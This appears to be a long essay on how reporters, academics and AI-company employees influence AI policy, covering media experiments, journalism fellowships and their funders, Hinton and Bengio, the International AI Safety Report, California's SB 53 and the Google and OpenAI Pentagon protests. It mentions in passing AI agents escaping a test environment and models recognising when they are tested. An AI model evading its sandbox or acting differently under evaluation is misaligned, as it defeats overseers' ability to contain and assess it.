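The best evidence on agenda setting comes from an experiment with real newsrooms. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American outlets. Groups of typically about three outlets agreed to publish articles on the same policy subject, such as jobs or immigration, at the same time. The researchers picked pairs of weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject and randomly chose which week got the articles. They then compared how much people discussed that policy area on Twitter in the two weeks.

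The articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to about 62.7 percent of a normal day's discussion, or a rise of about 9 percent over the seven days. News reports often gave the 62.7 percent figure without explaining it. A 9 percent rise is still a lot for a few small outlets, and the effect was similar across different groups of people.

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two experiments that randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or nothing. One experiment used 3,567 members of the public, according to Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, and the other about 2,200 policy experts and other elites. On average, the pieces moved readers' opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Yale Alumni Magazine quotes Coppock's estimate that this meant 10 to 15 percentage points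 more agreement with the writer. About half of the effect was gone after ten days, but the rest remained after thirty.

The opinion pieces barely changed readers' views on other issues, so readers were probably responding to the specific argument rather than adopting the writer's general outlook. *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) reports the researchers' estimate that an opinion piece costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. The pieces argued for libertarian policies such as a flat tax, and two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Random assignment makes the measured effects credible, but five pieces are a small sample of what newspapers print. An *Errata* note lists ten mistakes in the published article, none of which changes a conclusion.

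Neither experiment measured whether a decision maker acted differently. King and his colleagues counted posts, which a legislator can ignore. Coppock and his colleagues asked people to read an article and then asked their opinions, so they did not measure how many people would have read it without being asked. Neither team tested articles about catastrophic risk from AI.

Observational research links press coverage to what politicians do. In a 2010 study, James Snyder and David Strömberg compared congressional districts that match the area a newspaper serves with districts split among several papers, each of which has less reason to cover the local member. Members with less coverage testified at fewer hearings and were less likely to vote against their party, and their districts received less federal money. This suggests that regular coverage changes how members behave in general, but it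 is much weaker evidence about the effect of any particular article.

Long campaigns can also change opinion. Most of Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying *The Sun* after it falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* compares the area with other northern English counties over more than thirty years, and concludes that losing a strongly Eurosceptic newspaper made people there less hostile to the European Union. That kind of influence belongs mostly to owners and editors who set a newspaper's line for decades, rather than to individual reporters.

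### Video and newsletters

Video makers can reach people who never read newspapers. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, an advertisement for a three-month programme for twenty people who want to make videos and podcasts about AI safety, estimates that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the 50 cents to $3 that an opinion piece costs per mind changed would buy one to six hours of viewing, but nobody has measured how many minds that viewing changes.

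Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who evaluate AI safety projects for donors, tried to improve on raw viewing time. They multiplied it by scores for the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and how well the message matched the donors' aims. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* supports the three scores but argues against starting from viewing time if the aim is to get people to act. That seems right, because somebody who watches a forty-minute video and then writes to a legislator may matter more than hundreds who watch a short clip, and nobody can identify that person from viewing time. The scores also depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them.

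Advertising usually won't pay for this work. Long YouTube videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views, so a channel with 100,000 views a month earns at most about $1,000. Most creators therefore need a sponsor, a donor or another job.

Newsletters have smaller audiences, but some of their readers are journalists and policy staff. *Transformer*, which published Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison of the federal AI bills, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters. The Tarbell Center reports that The New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times have cited *Transformer*. Such citations show that a newsletter has reached other journalists, who can pass the information on to far more people.

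### Getting in and getting paid

Journalism is a shrinking profession. Pew Research Center counted 26 percent fewer newsroom jobs in the United States in 2020 than in 2008. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put reporters' median pay at about $60,000 in 2024 and expected the number of jobs to fall by about 4 percent over the following decade. According to Fortune, President Trump cut $1.1 billion from public broadcasting, and a private donor then gave $80 million to support NPR, the national radio network.

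AI reporting is an exception, largely because donors pay for it. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme in which fellows train remotely for three months, then work for nine months as reporters at outlets such as CBS News, TIME or MIT Technology Review, sometimes with an extra year. The programme also takes AI specialists who haven't been journalists. Most places are for people who already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong.

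Pay for Tarbell's AI reporting fellows has risen quickly. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, gave the stipend for early-career fellows as $60,000 to $80,000. The next class will get $75,000 to $120,000. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, will get up to $135,000. Tarbell set a deadline of 22 November 2026 for applications to that class, followed by a work test in December and January, interviews with Tarbell and with newsrooms, and a final choice in late March 2027.

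A fellow may earn more than a permanent reporter at the same outlet, but finding work after the fellowship can be hard. The Tarbell Center says that 42 percent of its former fellows have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelance, stay at their outlet with Tarbell funding or leave journalism. This suggests that a fellow's chance of getting a permanent newsroom job is below one half, though former fellows still have training and published work to show other employers.

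The Pulitzer Center, another nonprofit that funds reporting, offers up to $25,000 over ten months and has a different view of the subject. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* criticises technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The Center's nine fellows will investigate the physical infrastructure behind AI, surveillance and governments' use of models. The funding is better suited to reporters who want to cover harms that have already happened than to those who want to write about loss of control.

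### Who pays for AI coverage

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported on the subpoenas OpenAI had sent to its nonprofit critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but did not dispute the facts. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure.

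Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds congressional fellows, gave 89 percent, the investor Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1 percent. The institute's share understates its connection to the center, because Tallinn co-founded the institute. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

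The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argues that donors are slanting the news by paying to spread their own concerns through newsrooms too poor to refuse a free reporter. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects.

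Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says the center never directs coverage and that fellows and their editors have complete autonomy. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge told Tani that the fellows there answer to the outlets' own editors. Coefficient Giving also denies having any part in coverage decisions. An executive at one host outlet thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

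The Examiner's review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. It included articles on AI's energy use and on students cheating, which are not particular concerns of people worried about extinction. Tani found that fellows had broken news critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety lab, said that the fellows who interviewed him made fewer factual errors than most journalists, but he is one of Tarbell's donors.

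The replies are less convincing on selection. Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on their beliefs. But *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold leading AI companies to account. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them worry about AI risk. That invitation will attract people who share the concern, so the fellowship has the same selection problem as the congressional ones. Tani, Semafor's media editor, concluded that newsrooms should think twice about taking such fellows.

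The sums have grown since then. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would start making grants to newsrooms. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first two go to NPR: $480,000 for a video podcast called *Machine Gods* and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence. Tarbell's earlier grants were for $20,000 at most. The center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. A newsroom that has built a whole desk on a grant has more reason to worry about renewal than one that would only lose a fellow.

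Newsrooms also take money from the companies they cover. By January 2025 OpenAI had deals with 19 publishers and journalism organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised another $5 million and $3 million in credits for its technology to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a further commitment, half of it in credits. This money has not stopped critical reporting. Axios broke the news of the Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI in October 2026. Vox's parent company signed its own deal with OpenAI about a week after Piper's second article, too late to have affected it. It is much harder to check whether funding has kept editors from assigning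 other stories.

### Access, exaggeration and sources with an agenda

Companies and governments can reward reporters with access, such as interviews, early trials of a new model and advance notice of announcements. Losing access puts a reporter behind competitors on routine news, so reporters may go easy on a company to keep it. Officials can use the same pressure. Fortune reported that a judge ordered the White House in September 2026 to restore access for CNN, Politico and MS NOW. Piper depended less on OpenAI's goodwill because her main sources were former employees. Court filings and the safety frameworks that California now makes companies publish also give reporters material that press offices cannot withhold.

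Exaggeration is a particular danger with AI, since the true stories can sound like fiction. In 2023 news outlets around the world reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The colonel who had told the story then said he "misspoke" and that it was a thought experiment nobody had run. People who remember the correction may be slower to believe later reports, even of real incidents such as the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment. Good reporters can overstate too. Piper's first article said that Kokotajlo had surrendered his equity, but the company had only threatened to take it and soon promised not to.

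Sources nearly always want something. OpenAI's former employees had money at stake, and AI companies have reason to pass on damaging facts about their rivals. Tani describes how supporters of faster AI development encouraged coverage of the safety movement's influence in Washington, while that movement's donors were funding reporters. A reporter can use true information from an interested source, but should confirm it elsewhere and tell readers about the interest, so that the source doesn't in effect choose the story.

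## Academia: research, testimony and public standing

Reporters, legislators' aides and agency officials often call professors to explain AI incidents. Academics rarely decide anything themselves, so their platform is mostly their standing as experts.

### What a university post adds

Strangers take a professor's title as a sign that other specialists have examined the person's work, which helps professors get invited to testify, brief officials or join panels.

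An academic post can also protect unpopular speech. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial crisis, so a tenured professor can criticise a company that funds the department and keep the job. Most American academics lack this protection. The American Association of University Professors calculated that 68 percent of faculty worked off the tenure track in autumn 2021.

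The Constitution adds some protection at public universities. In *Garcetti*, the Supreme Court let agencies discipline officials for what they write on duty, but left open whether that rule covers scholarship and teaching. Several federal appeals courts have since decided that it doesn't, so a professor at a state university can usually publish a warning about AI as part of the job without being disciplined.

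### Routes from research to a decision

| Route | What it demands | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Months or years of work, and a result that other researchers accept | Few officials read it |
| Private briefing | A short, plain account and a contact who will arrange the meeting | Nobody has to act on it |
| Testimony | An invitation, a written statement and readiness for hostile questions | Committees pick witnesses who suit their purposes |
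| Expert panel | Months of drafting and compromise with other members | The official who asked for advice can ignore it |
| Scientific assessment | A review of a whole field, with many reviewers | It usually stops short of recommending anything |
| Public statement | A signature, or the work of collecting hundreds | It rarely contains a plan |

These routes often reinforce each other, because a paper can lead to an invitation to brief or testify. They can also take years to produce results. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified about AI risk before a Senate subcommittee. The two senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed licensing advanced AI that September. Three years later the senators were still asking for a vote on a bill.

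### The experiments with Brazilian mayors

The best evidence on briefings comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments run with Brazil's national association of municipalities.

The first tested whether politicians want research and believe it. The researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real evaluation, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they typically moved their guess about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter didn't change their guess at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not by as much as statistical theory would suggest. The researchers found little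 sign that officials discounted results they didn't like.

The second experiment measured effects on policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor described trials showing that such letters work, and attendees took home a short written summary. Of those invited, 37.9 percent attended. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

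About 32 percent of the uninvited municipalities adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Because keen mayors may have been more likely to attend, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, rather than attendees with non-attendees. They then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who didn't attend. The average effect of being invited, whether or not the mayor attended, works out at about 4 points. The 10-point estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anything from zero to about 20 points.

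Politicians' willingness to pay for research and update on it probably carries over to AI better than the finding about policy does. Reminder letters are cheap, nobody lobbies against them, and a mayor can order them without anyone else's approval. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that costlier or more controversial policies may be harder to influence, and that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. AI legislation needs many people's votes, and companies spend millions of dollars opposing it. There is also no trial measuring whether AI licensing prevents a catastrophe.

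AI policymakers also hear from experts on several sides. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the study, warns that interest groups may flood local politicians with selective evidence. A briefing on a cheap technical measure, such as a standard form for incident reports, might work about as well as the session in Brazil, but a briefing in favor of a government halt to AI development almost certainly wouldn't.

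### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton split his time between the University of Toronto and Google for a decade. He left Google in 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped create. That May he called the risk existential and said people should be working very hard on it, but he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). The following year he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

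Hinton now gets meetings that few other speakers could. Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September 2026 and said afterwards that perhaps a year remained to set limits. According to an AI-written summary published with the article, Hinton also proposed a law requiring shut-off mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected because of the possible effect on innovation.

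In November Hinton addressed the leaders of all 27 European Union countries at their first summit on AI. The other outside speaker was Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. The leaders had come mainly to discuss how Europe could catch up with the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first", with guardrails listed after funding and red tape. Hinton's warning made the headline in Burne (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

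He also gives others access to his audience. At that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he gave the stage to Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

It is much harder to trace a decision to Hinton. He and Bengio endorsed SB 1047, but California's governor vetoed it. He also signed the coalition letter about OpenAI's restructuring, but the attorneys general were already investigating. His example is hard to copy, because he left Google at the end of a long career, with a reputation that no longer depended on an employer.

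Bengio kept his post at the Université de Montréal while building new institutions. He is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design (Scott, 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*). In September 2026 he told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control", and a week later he addressed the United Nations Security Council.

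In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published in full, Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. They would also have to report every security incident and carry liability insurance. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China, where most frontier companies are based, can each veto its decisions.

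### The 2023 statement and what followed

Both men signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement contained no specific policy proposals, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign together.

The British government announced an international AI safety summit the following week and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed there that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up a public body to test models. The statement may have helped prompt these steps, but the prime minister had already discussed existential risk with the heads of the same three companies six days before it was published.

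Scientists have since made more detailed demands. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Because the letter's demands are specific, it is also easier to see if they are not met.

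### The International AI Safety Report

The summit also gave academics a lasting role. The countries at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit hosted by India.

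Governments advise on the report but don't control it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the report's content, according to Bengio (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report*, one of the shorter updates published between editions, that the panel gives only technical feedback and doesn't endorse any policy.

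Government delegates to the UN's climate panel approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but those governments then find it harder to dispute the science. The AI report's writers have more freedom, but governments have less of a stake in the result. A country can also withdraw its support. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first.

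The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well people can manage them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition finds that some models can tell when they are being tested. This matters for regulation because it makes good test results before release weaker evidence of how those models will behave afterwards.

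An official can cite a report like this without appearing to take a campaigner's side, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular law. One contributor among more than a hundred probably has little influence. The chair and the small writing team have much more, because they decide which risks get a chapter and how confidently to describe them.

Bengio's two roles may conflict, because he chairs a report that avoids recommendations while campaigning for licensing in his own name. Opponents of licensing can use this to question the report's neutrality, although its many contributors and reviewers limit how much his opinions could shape it.

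### California's expert panel

California offers the clearest example of academic advice leading to law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. He then asked a group of experts to supply that analysis.

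The group had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley dean; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Leading the Future's two major donors. This made it harder for the industry to dismiss the panel as alarmist. It also meant the governor had chosen advisers unlikely to bring back the bill he had just vetoed.

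The panel published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished in June. Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report took no position on any particular bill, but many of its ideas went into SB 53, which Senator Wiener expanded in July.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make companies disclose safety and security practices | Requires published safety frameworks and reports on new models |
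| Collect reports of serious incidents | Requires reports to the state's emergency services office |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects mainly staff whose job involves catastrophic risks |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect independent researchers legally | Requires companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but doesn't make them use any or protect researchers |
| Disclose how companies acquire training data | Leaves this out, though another state law covers part of it |
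| Keep the thresholds for coverage up to date | Tells a state agency to propose changes every year |

The law does the most on disclosure and the least to let outsiders check what companies disclose. CalMatters (2025) noted that the draft also suggested companies should tell developers who build on their models about risks and vulnerabilities.

The panel's influence is unusually well documented. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the panel's recommendations, and the law's opening findings name the panel (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But Wiener's bill contained whistleblower protections before the panel published anything, and transparency was an obvious compromise after the veto. The experts' main contribution may have been to give the governor a reason to sign. They could do this because he had asked for their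 advice. The same recommendations from uninvited professors would probably have had much less effect.

### Time, incentives and money

Academics take a long time to gain this kind of standing. A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, and tenure another six or seven, so a student who starts in 2027 might get tenure around 2039, but Hinton thinks Congress has about a year to act. Someone who expects the important decisions to come soon would do better to join an established professor's project, because junior researchers do much of the drafting on panels and assessments. Bommasani, for example, was still early in his career when he co-wrote California's report.

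Universities also do little to reward public work. Hiring and tenure committees mainly count papers, citations and grants, and a month spent preparing testimony produces none of these. A young professor who often appears in the press may look less serious to colleagues. The risk falls after tenure, but by then many people have had a decade to get into the habit of avoiding public work.

Even tenure doesn't guarantee candour. In an October 2026 letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, although he had tenure throughout, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He wrote that the release of ChatGPT changed his mind.

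Academics' need for money puts more direct pressure on them. Training a frontier model costs far more than a university can spend, so academics who want to study one usually depend on a company for access, computing power or grants. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A professor may therefore hesitate to criticise a company that students hope to work for. Donors worried about catastrophe also fund university research, so critics can also question the independence of academics who warn about AI. Disclosing the funding lets readers judge whether it influenced the work, but doesn't make the academics less dependent on it.

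Governments can also put pressure on academics through funding and visas. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard, and a federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. Columbia agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle its own dispute and recover its funding. The government also revoked foreign students' visas over political speech, a serious threat in a field that draws many of its doctoral students from abroad. None of these disputes was about AI risk, but they show that tenure protects a professor's job better than it protects the grants, laboratory and students needed for research.

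### Speaking beyond one's field

Critics say that computer scientists who warn of extinction are using their authority in one subject to make claims in another. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting, economics or the design of regulators. For example, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, partly because the job involves more than reading scans.

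The criticism is stronger for some claims than for others. Researchers who build AI systems are well placed to judge whether anyone can reliably inspect or correct one. Bengio recommended liability insurance to the Security Council, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether it would make companies more careful, and an insurance economist would be a better witness on that. California's panel partly solved this problem by combining computer scientists with legal scholars, though nobody is an established expert on the probability of an event that has never happened.

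### The case that the risk is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from the power it has in the world. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to adapt with familiar tools such as audits, access limits and security checks.

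They also think that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because they aren't based on past cases or an accepted theory. Drastic measures also carry risks, since restricting who may build advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. Other academics, including the linguist Emily Bender, argue that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products and distracts from the harm AI already does.

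Academics who warn about extinction can also raise present harms. In the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls job losses, fake videos and cyberattacks very important and urgent. In his UN speech, Bengio responded to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing by saying that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in 2026 make it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical. But they didn't cause a catastrophe, and better models don't by themselves refute the argument that AI will be adopted slowly. That argument is weakest where companies quickly give AI agents wide access to computer systems, as some developers already do.

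Most researchers are somewhere between the two camps. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and being good at research doesn't imply being able to forecast well.

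Public disagreement among experts weakens a warning, sometimes more than it should. In a 2014 survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. The psychologist Derek Koehler later showed people how many experts took each side of various economic questions. When he added one comment from each side, readers became worse at telling near-agreement from an even split, although they could still see the numbers. A television debate between Hinton and LeCun could similarly make expert opinion look evenly divided, whatever most researchers think.

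AI researchers do disagree about the risk, though, and a professor who hides this will lose credibility when the next witness contradicts them. It is safer to discuss the probability of disaster separately from the proposed measure, because researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and at 50 percent can both support making companies report escaped agents. They are much less likely to agree on an international regulator with the power to stop a training run.

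## Technology companies: how staff and executives influence decisions from within

People who work at an AI company can sometimes delay a dangerous model themselves, rather than just recommend a delay as a professor might, because the company needs them to write the code, run the safety tests and approve the release. But most employees have little say over the company's direction, and confidentiality agreements cover much of what they could tell the public.

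### Why companies listen to their staff

Staff have power mainly because they are hard to replace. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies compete for them. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A successor also needs time to learn how the company's systems work, and a few months is a long delay when competitors release new models several times a year.

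Employees also know things their managers don't, such as which safety test the team rushed, so an executive who wants an honest account of the risks depends on employees' willingness to give one. Companies care what their staff think of competitors, because companies are always recruiting and staff could apply to work elsewhere. After OpenAI took a Pentagon contract in February 2026 on terms Anthropic had refused, KQ2 reported that many OpenAI employees "really respect" Anthropic for its stand.

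Employees' power seems to be shrinking. A former Google engineer said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hope AI will replace some of them. Google had also shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise. Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Ordinary programmers will probably lose their bargaining power before the few people who direct research do.

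### From an argument at work to a refusal

The mildest way to influence a decision is to argue about it at work. An engineer can propose another test, ask for an extra week or suggest leaving out a risky feature. Nobody keeps a record of most of these conversations, so there is little evidence of how often they succeed. They probably work best on questions that a team can settle by itself. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's 2026 Pentagon contract, but he failed.

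Some employees have a formal role in release decisions, which gives them a right to be heard before a model is released. Others can object in writing, which is harder to ignore because a regulator or plaintiff may later obtain the document and ask why a manager did nothing. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel, and to pass their reports to the company's directors every quarter.

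In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo criticizing Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back five days later (Fortune, 2025).

A collective letter shows managers how many people object and makes it harder to single anyone out. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it may not protect them for signing a letter about what the company sells or to whom.

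Employees can also refuse to do the work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined early that year to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that Google had postponed it. Nine were enough because the work needed their skills. If anyone can do a task, a manager can reassign it and may dismiss the person who refused.

### Which roles carry authority

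A role carries real authority if the person in it can stop a release. Chief executives have this authority, and so do the research leaders who decide what to train and how much computing power each team gets. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has it too, but the company's internal safety advisory group only makes recommendations, which leaders can reject.

Leading a safety team may carry less authority than the title implies. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team for controlling highly capable AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a pattern at technology companies, in which safety staff run into obstacles, some speak out, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation while announcing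 that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

People who test models for dangerous abilities can have more influence than their rank suggests, because those who decide on releases rely on their reports. Frontier companies now publish safety frameworks describing what they will do if a model shows a certain ability. If a tester finds that ability, the company has to act or break its own framework, which would violate California law.

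Before accepting a role, applicants can ask who must approve a release, who can overrule that person, and how much computing power the team controls. They can also ask for an example of a release that someone in the role delayed. If nobody can think of one, the role is probably advisory.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract to work on it. According to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, they also wanted a public policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". Gizmodo (2018) reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen had resigned. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a separate letter in support.

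On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI work. A week after the announcement, Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Work under the 18-month contract continued until it expired in March 2019.

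The signatories succeeded even though they made up only about 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company. The contract's low value made it easier for Google to give in. Google had told staff that it was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for much more later. The letter had less effect on the military than on Google, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

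Google removed its pledge on weapons from its public principles in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

That agreement followed a dispute in which Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their employers to hold to the same limits. They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, which could work only while nobody knew the others' positions. Engadget later counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google. By early March there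 were nearly 900, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the first count. The Decoder reports that the company accepted "all lawful use", the wording Anthropic had been trying to avoid. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff that OpenAI would keep some control by building its own safety systems, choosing which models to deploy, and running them only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones.

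Many employees were still unhappy, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add to the contract. The main addition bans intentionally using the systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*. FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal* reports that the new terms also cover commercially purchased data, such as the personal data that American agencies can legally buy from brokers and analyse with AI. Altman added, in a post quoted by Townhall, that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further change to the contract.

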